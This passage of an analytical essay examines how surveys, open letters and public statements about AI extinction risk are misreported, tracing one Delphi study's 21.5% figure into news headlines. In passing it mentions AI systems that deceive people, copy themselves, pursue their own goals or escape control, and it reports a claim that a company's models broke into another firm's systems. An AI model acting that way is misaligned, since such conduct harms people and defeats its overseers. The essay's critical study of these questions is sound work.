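The word "most" is less well supported. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up just under half of the researchers invited, and response rates did differ by about that much between some career groups. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would make up 31%. Among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their field, the share was 48%. "Many AI researchers" would be accurate in all of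 these cases.

Another doubt is whether people who write 5% mean it. In an experiment reported with the 2022 forecasting tournament, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". If AI researchers reacted the same way, they might actually believe the risk is tiny. AI Impacts replies that someone who means one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject don't give lower figures. On the direct questions, their median was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. The reply is persuasive for answers of 20% or 50%, but somewhat less so for 5%, which some people may use to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Asking AI researchers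 the question with the lightning example would be a better test than either argument.

Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University objects that surveys like this "don't have a good track record" of forecasting. The New Scientist report, reprinted by OODA Loop, includes this objection alongside a 2012 study that found AI experts' long-run predictions no more accurate than the public's. That is a reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger, but it matters less for Grace's use of the result. She writes that people had often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that the public could take comfort from this if it were true. Evidence that researchers do worry is enough to refute that assumption, even if their forecasts are wrong.

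Other surveys give her claim weaker support. The journal paper cites one from 2019, in which the median machine-learning researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance. It also cites a 2022 survey of language researchers that came closer to asking about plausibility directly. In that survey, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. However, only 327 of about 6,300 people in the target group took part, and most of AI Impacts' questions had no such deadline. Some of those who disagreed might also have given a probability of 5% if asked, because people can call something implausible without thinking it almost impossible.

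Someone can also believe the risk isn't minuscule and still have little sympathy for people who worry about it. AI Impacts asked 671 of its 2023 survey respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". If those 671 resembled the rest of the sample, at least one respondent in eight both gave one of those answers and put the chance of AI turning out extremely badly at 5% or more.

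## How a result changes between report and headline

Researchers publish a summary figure alongside definitions and conditions, but most readers see only the figure. In June 2026, the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released a study in which experts gave one kind of AI catastrophe an average probability of 21.5%. Eight weeks later, one news site had reported that average as a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", and another had reported it as something that one in five scientists think.

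### What the 21.5% measured

The figure comes from a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 people from 37 countries in September 2025 and again in October and November. Before the second and third rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons given for them. About four in five (214) completed all three rounds.

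The respondents were specialists in AI risk, not AI researchers in general. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on the subject. The team found some through its own list or colleagues' recommendations, and others volunteered through a public form. Only nine reported working for a company that builds the most advanced AI. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts.

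The study covered 24 risks, and participants judged the severity only of those they knew about. One risk was "dangerous capabilities", meaning mass harm from AI systems that can deceive people, hack computers, help design weapons or copy themselves, whether through misuse, accident or a system pursuing its own aims. According to the supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 120 of the 272 participants listed this risk as an area of expertise. The 21.5% figure therefore comes from at most 120 people, though nearly every account of it mentions 272.

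MIT FutureTech gives the wording of the question on a page of interactive charts. The question was how likely each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, was to result from the risk between 2025 and 2030, assuming "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI. Each expert divided 100 points among the five levels. The 21.5% is the average number of points experts gave to "catastrophic". Two experts who gave it 3 and 40 points would also average 21.5.

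The team defined catastrophic harm in ten ways. More than a million deaths would count, but so would $100 billion in financial losses with no deaths, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, or a "total surveillance state". If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts were to judge it by the worst. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already seemed to do more damage than that every year.

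Saeri and colleagues concede that the ten definitions may not be equally serious. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, may be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some experts concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as money. The average doesn't show how many of the 21.5 points stood for people dying. The threshold clearly matters. Estimates for 2030 from earlier forecasting projects, in which a catastrophe had to kill around 800 million people, ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Different people made those estimates, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of at least sixtyfold.

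### An interval that leaves out the disagreement

The paper gives a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the average. This interval measures uncertainty about the average itself, but a reader could easily mistake it for the range in which most of the experts' answers fell and conclude that they roughly agreed.

The team calculated the interval by bootstrapping. They drew a new sample of the same size from the existing answers, allowing any answer to be picked more than once, calculated its average, and repeated this many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of those averages. It indicates how far the average might have moved if the team had recruited a different group of similar experts.

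This reveals little about individual answers. Suppose 84 of 120 experts give catastrophe a 5% chance and the other 36 give it 60%. The mean is (84 × 5 + 36 × 60) / 120 = 21.5%, and the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 26%, almost the same as the published one. Yet no expert's answer falls inside the interval. If 480 experts had split in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 19% to 24%, but the experts would disagree just as much.

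The published interval also gives an estimate of how spread out the real answers were. It extends about 4.75 points either side of the mean. Dividing that by 1.96 (the usual multiplier for a 95% interval) and multiplying by the square root of 120 gives a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the mean) of about 26.5 points. If only 100 of the 120 answered, it would be about 24.

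That is a very wide spread for an average of 21.5%. Answers can't be lower than zero, so if no expert had gone above 43%, twice the mean, the standard deviation could have been at most 21.5 points. Some experts must therefore have put the chance of catastrophe above 43%, and many must have been well below the average to balance them. The invented panel, with its cluster at 5% and its minority at 60%, may be close to the real distribution, though other distributions would fit the same figures.

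Saeri and colleagues write that experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes, and name dangerous capabilities among the risks with more disagreement. Their formal test for consensus required at least 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They applied it to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, and many passed. They did not apply it to the estimates of harm, because it doesn't suit answers given as probabilities. But people know Delphi studies as a way of building consensus, and a journalist who knows only that could reasonably assume that the panel had agreed on 21.5%.

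Participants read one another's reasons twice and still disagreed, and written comments in the supplement show some of the range of their views. On the risk that AI pursues goals of its own, one participant thought catastrophic risk "quite likely" because they expected dangerous misalignment to go undetected at first, while another thought current tools were not advanced enough to have goals. On dangerous capabilities, one participant wrote that the harm was already severe because AI had added to the casualties of drone warfare in Ukraine.

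Bootstrapping also treats the answers as independent, but by November the participants had seen everyone else's twice during the rounds of feedback. If they moved towards the early answers, a new panel's estimate could be further from 21.5% than the interval suggests.

### From the paper to the news

The universities announced the study first. MIT Sloan published *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) on 3 June, and the University of Queensland published *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) two days later. MIT Sloan also ran a feature by Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. Axios, a general news site, covered the study on 27 July in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*. International Business Times followed two days later with *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related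 Risks* (2026), which credits Axios. The news feed AInauten condensed the story to a few lines under the same headline as Axios's.

| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Mean likelihood of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities: 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | The starting point |
| MIT Sloan | 18 of the 24 risks are "more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes" | Averages became what "experts judged", with no interval or spread |
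| University of Queensland | "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI" | Separate averages for 18 risks became one judgement about AI |
| Burnham | Harms that include "the potential for more than 1 million deaths" | Deaths became potential deaths |
| Axios | A "one-in-five chance" of mass harm "that could kill millions" | One kind of catastrophe stood in for all ten |
| AInauten | "mass harm killing millions" | "Could" disappeared |
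| International Business Times | "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities" | A probability became a share of people |

Some of the simplification happens in the paper itself. Its abstract reports that "experts judged" 18 of 24 risks to have a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes, without mentioning that these are averages or that the experts disagreed. The qualifications are in the footnotes, one of which explains that the figures summarise belief, not measured frequencies, and that a small change to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%. In the first takeaway on its public page about the study, MIT writes that the risks themselves "carry" a probability of at least 10%, and mentions the experts only in the sentence below.

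MIT Sloan gave its announcement an alarming headline but was careful in much of the rest. It included the financial threshold as well as the deaths, identified the participants as specialists in AI risk, and warned readers not to add the separate probabilities together. That warning is important because the combined probability depends on how the risks are related. With 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 were descriptions of the same event. The experts gave no answers that would show where between these figures the true probability lies.

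The Queensland announcement merges the probabilities of separate risks into one claim, though it doesn't add them up. It reports Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, as saying that experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. The arithmetic is sound, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. By the same reasoning, anyone who accepts the averages should put the overall chance at 21.5% or more. But the experts judged the risks one at a time, and the team never asked them about AI as a whole. A reader who compares this 10% with another survey's probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore comparing a figure inferred from separate answers with one that experts gave directly.

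Neither announcement mentions the 21.5%. Axios took it from the paper, along with the 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and opened with a one-in-five chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions". But the experts estimated the probability that dangerous capabilities would lead to catastrophic harm, not the probability that AI would acquire them, and at least one expert thought AI already had them.

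The second half is the more important change. A market crash that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would meet the study's definition, but few people reading about harm that could kill millions would think of one. The story gives the full definition correctly further down, but someone who reads only the first sentence won't see it, and AInauten condensed that sentence into "killing millions". The AInauten item does add that such estimates are opinion and that "the spread stays wide", a point missing from the much longer Axios story.

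The Axios story also makes several smaller errors that simplify the result. Its headline presents the five risks as those with the highest potential for catastrophe, but the researchers chose them by average severity across all five levels of harm. By the chance of catastrophe alone, AI pursuing its own goals (about 17%) would rank well above false information (12.8%), which is on the list. Axios also wrote that the chances stayed above 10% if companies and governments took sensible precautions, but this is true of only three of the five risks. Competitive pressure between AI developers fell from 16.6% to 7%, and false information was also no longer above 10%. The phrase "the next five years" was out of date too, since the period the experts considered ends in September 2030, about four years after the story appeared.

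The trade site IDM ran a largely accurate report under a dramatic headline, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The opening paragraph presents deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy or privacy as alternatives. However, the report says the panel "has found" a very real risk, which suggests a discovery when the panel had only made a judgement.

Burnham's feature makes a small change to the study's definition of a catastrophe. The study defines it as more than a million deaths, but the feature includes the *potential* for more than a million deaths, which could cover a near miss. International Business Times, which links to the feature, printed this version in quotation marks under its headline as the study's own definition.

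### When a chance becomes a head count

The International Business Times headline makes a different error from the Axios opening and misleads readers in the opposite direction. If one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, then four in five presumably don't, so a result that many people would find frightening reads as the opinion of a worried minority. The article's first sentence correctly gives a 20% chance, so the error may be the headline writer's, but many people read only the headline.

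A mean probability doesn't show how many experts hold a view. On the invented panel, 84 experts put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and 36 put it at 60%, which gives a mean of 21.5%. All 120 think catastrophe is possible and 30% think it is more likely than not, so neither share is the "one in five" that a reader might infer from the mean. The mean would be the same if all 120 had answered 21.5%, but then none of them would think catastrophe more likely than not.

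The team also asked all 272 participants to pick up to three risks that most concerned them, and 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities, which by coincidence is also about one in five. "One in five experts name dangerous AI capabilities among their top concerns" would have been an accurate headline, though about a different question. That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because even the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

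The project behind the study makes the same mistake as journalists. On its page of charts, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, it explains that the bars for each risk show "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". In fact, every expert divided 100 points among all five levels instead of choosing one. On the page for a related chart, MIT FutureTech correctly describes each cell as the average allocation. If a research group can make this mistake about its own data, a headline writer working from someone else's story is likely to make it too.

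The news site Decrypt had made the same swap two and a half years earlier, in January 2024. The median respondent to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, but Decrypt wrote that only around 5% of researchers saw a high chance of extinction. As with "One In Five Think", this makes the result sound reassuring, because it turns a typical respondent's estimate into the opinion of a small minority.

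The 5% is also wrong as a share of respondents. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance. On the general question about the long run, one in ten respondents, twice Decrypt's figure, gave a chance of 25% or more. The share probably falls to 5% at some threshold, but that isn't where the figure came from.

Other outlets covered the same survey without this mistake. Gizmodo's headline reported that researchers say there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and New Scientist's was nearly identical. Both kept the 5% as a probability, but they presented the median answer as a joint statement and left out disempowerment. The Washington Examiner's "5% or greater risk" was better, because at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more. The Examiner also made the risk depend on "superintelligence". That fits the survey's general question, which assumed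 very capable machines, but not the direct questions.

Vox's headline had no number: "Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created, new study finds". It conveys that the experts disagreed with one another and that many of them individually expected good outcomes while taking bad ones seriously, both of which a single percentage hides. It doesn't indicate how large the risk might be. But it is only one word longer than Gizmodo's headline, so lack of space can't explain why headlines so often leave out the disagreement.

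The Scientific American article headlined "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" reports criticisms of the survey's questions and sample, some of them reasonable. The critics may be right that the survey exaggerated how worried researchers are. But the headline turns their criticisms into a verdict on the risks themselves, which nobody could reach without knowing how large those risks are.

### Press releases

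*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) found that much of the exaggeration scientists often blame on journalists was already in university press releases. The researchers collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They compared the claims in the press releases and news stories with those in the papers, looking for three kinds of exaggeration.

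| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it if the press release did | News stories that contained it if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about people based on research in animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The differences are very large, but the study was observational. Some papers may invite exaggeration, so that press officers and journalists would overstate them independently. That could explain part of the gap, but it's harder to believe that it explains the whole jump from 10% to 86%, especially as reporters often work from the press release and have little time to read the paper. The researchers also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases led to more coverage, so universities may gain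 nothing from exaggerating.

The Delphi story fits this pattern only in part, because news organisations made the most damaging changes. News coverage did copy the "potential for" a million deaths word for word from a university's website. But neither university's announcement contained the image of millions killed, and both included the alternatives to mass death. Axios printed an accurate definition but still led with the deaths.

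One story can't outweigh 462 press releases, but there is also reason to expect reporting on AI risk surveys to differ from reporting on health research. The British study measured overstatement of cause, advice and relevance to humans, and most errors in reporting a survey of probabilities are of other kinds. Misreporting a probability as a share of people, for example, isn't an exaggeration in the study's sense, and it can make the finding look weaker. The evidence suggests that a mistake in an announcement will probably reach the public, but it gives less reason to think that a careful announcement will prevent mistakes.

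### Clicks

News sites earn money from readers' attention, and there is good experimental evidence that gloomy headlines attract slightly more of it. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used the records of Upworthy, an American site known for stories that spread on social media. Upworthy used to write several headlines for a story, show them to visitors at random, and keep the one that got the most clicks. The records cover 22,743 of these experiments, with about 105,000 versions of stories shown more than 370 million times.

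Each reader's headline was chosen at random, so a difference in clicks within an experiment must come from the headline or from chance. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it.

That 2.3% is easy to misreport because it is a relative increase. The archive records about 5.7 million clicks, so visitors clicked roughly 1.5% of the time. One more negative word would add three or four clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appears. That hardly matters for a single story, but it adds up for a publisher that tests headlines all day and keeps the winners.

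The study gives only weak support for the idea that clicks explain "could kill millions". Upworthy's stories were mostly human-interest pieces from the mid-2010s, and the experiments compared words, not probabilities or claims about experts. Words associated with sadness attracted clicks, but words associated with fear slightly reduced them, which counts against the idea that frightening people about AI reliably attracts an audience. A preference for bad news also can't explain why Decrypt made the AI Impacts survey sound more comforting than it was. Simple confusion about percentages is a better explanation for both that and "One In Five Think".

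### Summaries written by AI

Many people now get research findings from a chatbot's summary, which is another step where details can be lost. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific abstracts and articles, which were mostly medical. It checked whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals supported. A summary might extend a statement about the patients in a trial to patients in general, change the past tense ("was effective") to the present ("is effective"), or turn a finding into a recommendation.

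Some models rarely overgeneralised in their summaries. Others, including versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama that were current at the time, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more. Compared with human experts' summaries of the same medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation (odds ratio 4.85). If 10% of the human summaries overgeneralised, for example, about 35% of the models' summaries would.

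The errors Peters and Chin-Yee counted closely resemble what happens to expert surveys. "The 120 or fewer specialists who judged this risk in late 2025 gave catastrophe an average of 21.5%" describes particular people in the past, but it can become "Experts put the risk at one in five", a general claim in the present tense. A model that makes this kind of change to a drug trial's results will probably make it to a survey's too, although Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test surveys or probabilities. Their percentages are a poor guide to chatbots in late 2026, because developers have since replaced all the models in the study. Among those models, the newer ones tended to do worse than the older ones, so there was no sign then that the problem was going away by itself.

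The Delphi team also used a language model to summarize the panel's comments, and between rounds it showed participants the summary above the comments themselves. An example in the supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* condenses 12 comments on AI systems with goals of their own. It reports that "skepticism dominates" about whether practical precautions would be enough, but it also describes the minority who found the whole risk implausible, so it kept much of the disagreement. One participant quoted a line from the summary about AI having no true goals and spent several paragraphs arguing against it, though the line was the model's paraphrase of a colleague whose own words were available just below.

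## When letters, quoted individuals and viral posts stand for the field

Many claims about what AI experts think rest on an open letter, a quote from a famous scientist or a viral post rather than a survey. Journalists and campaigners cite these sources, and readers take them as the view of the profession. They can be good evidence of what the people named think, but they can't show how many others agree, because nobody has asked the others.

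### Counting only the people who agree

An open letter is like a survey in which "yes" is the only possible answer. Organisers write a text, show it to the people they can reach, and publish the names of those who sign it. Readers can't tell from the list whether someone who is missing disagreed with the letter, never saw it, or was away when it circulated.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 called for making extinction risk from AI a global priority. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explains that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion", a purpose that suits this format. The signatures showed that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the risk seriously. But the number of signatures is a poor measure of how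 many AI experts agreed, since philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists signed too.

The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", also goes further than the sentence people signed. It compares the size of the two risks, but the signatories only endorsed a comparison of how much priority the risks deserve. Someone who thinks nuclear war is far more likely than extinction from AI could still have signed.

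Employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, and the number of signatures can be compared, at least roughly, with the size of each company's staff. Andrew Trask divided the signatures on the first evening by each company's headcount on LinkedIn, and the blogger thezvi reproduces his count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Share of staff who had signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
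|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |
| All three | 4% | 1,095 | 26,259 |

These shares are approximate. Both the headcounts and the signatures include everyone from researchers to sales staff. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the same evening includes a recruiter, an account executive and someone from Google Cloud, which is not part of DeepMind.

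A writer could dismiss the letter by accurately reporting that 96% of staff didn't sign it, but that figure would be almost meaningless, because the letter had been public for less than a day and nobody knows how many of the 96% had read it. The share of staff who agreed with the letter could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. A letter making the opposite request might also have collected a thousand names from the same 26,000 people.

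The list also over-represents Anthropic, whose staff provided 533 (47%) of the 1,134 signatures in the saved copy but make up about a fifth of the staff in Trask's count. Across all the companies, 267 signatories were anonymous. Some may have feared consequences at work, although Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape its wording. This support presumably made the letter easier to sign than one the companies opposed.

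An earlier letter suggests that the number of signatures depends heavily on a letter's text and circumstances. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. According to the institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed, none of them in company leadership. Nine months later, Anthropic employees alone accounted for 533 signatures on the new letter. Opinion inside Anthropic may well have shifted in that time, but that is unlikely to explain all of an 89-fold increase. The second letter made a much milder request, had the employers' backing, and appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems.

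### Tools for pacing, or a slowdown

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but did not ask anyone to slow down.

Nolan's (2026) Fortune story, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains this clearly and quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause." But in the headline, the workers ask for help with "an AI slowdown plan". That wording has some basis, since one signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, wrote that "we need a plan" for slowing down in case it becomes necessary. Readers who see only the headline can't tell whether the workers intend a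 slowdown or want to be prepared for one, and many will assume that 1,200 AI workers want a slowdown.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) opens with "America's AI architects" converging on a "chilling consensus" that the pace of progress may soon demand a slowdown. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta signed, so "architects" is fair for some of the names. "Consensus" is harder to defend, because about 4% of staff at the three largest contributors had signed by the first evening.

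Even the signatories didn't share one view, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Their published comments range widely:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon be urgent.
- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
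- Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing "could do more harm than good", and signed because he preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one.
- John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

The wording made this possible because, as thezvi observes, it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. He thinks the vagueness was deliberate and justified, since a more explicit text would have attracted fewer names. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that the letter was "softpedaling". He suggested that a franker version of its first sentence would be that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. That summary also compresses opinion, since a quarter of the respondents to the general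 question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, which is outside both of his ranges.

Schulman also wrote that the letter would help to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Companies that fear being the only one to slow down may act differently once they know that their rivals share the worry. A public list of names serves that purpose better than an anonymous survey because everyone can see who has committed themselves. But the organisers and signatories were therefore trying to change how much agreement people perceived, which is a good reason not to use their list to measure actual agreement.

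### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

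Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He added that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Other current and former employees of AI companies followed.

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reaction to Coxon with the reaction to earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which made a similar complaint about safety, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days and later 150 million, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million *people*,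 but one person can account for several views.

Most of the public statements included a claim about what colleagues thought, and the wording of those claims varied.

| Person | Position | People described as sharing the worry |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | "The people building AI" |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment science at Anthropic | "we" |
| Samuel Marks | Safety researcher at Anthropic | "AI developers", especially senior ones |
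| Anna Wang | Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | Her "peers", among whom it was "a common sentiment" |
| Alex Turner | Formerly Google DeepMind | "many researchers" |
| Nathan Lambert | Author of the newsletter Interconnects | "a substantial group" of company employees, though perhaps not a majority |

Coxon might naturally have used his phrase whether 20% or 80% of his colleagues agreed with him, though it sounds as if it refers to everyone in the business. Fortune was more careful, writing that "some" people working on AI hold this belief. The word "could" also covers people who put the chance at 1%.

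Lambert's testimony is useful because he disagrees with Coxon. Writing in Interconnects, he puts the probability of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing", and worries more about cyberattacks and biological risks. Yet he accepts that many employees of the leading companies sincerely hold views like Coxon's. He also thinks their surroundings distort their judgement, and reports that his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agree, though those friends, like Coxon's colleagues, are not a random sample of the field.

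Some critics dismissed the warnings as marketing. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports the charge that the companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract favourable regulation. The charge is implausible in Coxon's case. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity was due to vest. People who stayed still had a financial interest, but that alone doesn't show they were insincere.

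The episode is therefore good evidence that some people inside the companies, including some in charge of safety, seriously worry about extinction. Coxon's job was in pretraining, so the worry isn't confined to safety teams. But the episode can't show how common the worry is, because employees who agreed with a former colleague could say so in a short reply, while those who disagreed had to contradict him in public and risk looking as if they were defending their employer. A handful of posts can't confirm Marks's claim that senior staff are more concerned, but an anonymous survey of employees could easily test it.

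It is even weaker evidence of what AI experts in general think. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 5% chance that, if progress was rapid, an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's estimate is at least twice as high, for a worse outcome and a much earlier date. He may know things the panel didn't, and the panel answered before the summer's security incidents. But reporting "more than 10% within a decade" as the view of AI experts presents an unusually high estimate as typical.

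### Lists of experts and stories of a split

News coverage of the week tended to list the warnings together. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Hubinger's figure alongside Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's 20% and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly", but gives no low estimate. Amodei's phrase could cover outcomes well short of extinction. The article gives more context than most readers got, explaining that a 10% estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

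Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) promises "9 AI experts" who warn that AI could kill us all very soon. One of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction". He was plainly worried about where AI was heading, but he had declined to endorse the claim in the headline. A more basic problem with any list of nine is that the opposite list would be just as easy to compile, since about 140 researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey put the risk at zero.

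In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) cites Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Loss of control and extinction are different outcomes, though Christiano also wrote that most people could die if control were lost.

Reporting also blurred the deadlines. Axios opened its report on the "insiders" by writing that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". Coxon did claim that, but Hubinger said "next decade", which runs until 2036.

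Coxon and Hubinger had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so a reader who adds the September warnings to the 1,100 signatures as new evidence counts some opinions twice. The September statements were also not independent of one another, since most were replies to Coxon.

Lichtenberg describes two mechanisms that can make agreement look larger than it is. In an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so they repeat it more. In an information cascade, people reasonably give weight to what others have already said. Suppose two engineers announce that the danger is serious. A third has doubts but says she agrees, because she thinks two colleagues are more likely to be right than she is. A fourth now sees three people in agreement, although only two of them gave their own judgement. Either cascade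 can spread a true claim as well as a false one, so the size of the reaction to Coxon is no evidence about whether he was right.

Other reports presented the week as a conflict. The title of Constantin's article for search engines and social media describes a warning that "split Silicon Valley". In the headline on the page, AI researchers back the warning "as the Pentagon rejects it", after an official there dismissed it as a "doom loop". A disagreement between researchers and a defence official isn't a split among AI experts, and it doesn't show how many experts doubt the warning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that week that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Someone could accept that policy argument and still believe everything Coxon wrote.

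### Famous sceptics

People who want to play down the risk can also cite a famous name, often Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and journalists call all three "godfathers" of AI. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, while LeCun has called Amodei "deluded about the dangers" of current systems. A writer can therefore quote a godfather in support of either side. Counting all three gives the worried side a majority, but three people are hardly a better sample of the field than one.

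In its headline, The Decoder said LeCun's remark about Amodei revealed a "deep industry split". The surveys do show a split, but one man's comment can't show how deep it is.

People also treat LeCun's authority on one subject as if it carried over to another. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reports his objections to predictions of mass unemployment, not extinction. On jobs, he told people to listen to economists instead of several famous AI researchers and executives, himself included. Capacity quotes him: "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic." Morgan makes the same point about predictive expertise, and it would apply to LeCun's views on extinction as much as to Hinton's.

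Dismissive claims about the whole field can be as loose as Coxon's. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* states, without citing a survey, that "most AI experts in academia and industry" see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species. This may be true, because the words "imminent" and "scientific support" make the claim narrow enough that a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance this century could agree. But readers are more likely to conclude that most experts think the danger is imaginary, which the surveys contradict.

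### One against one

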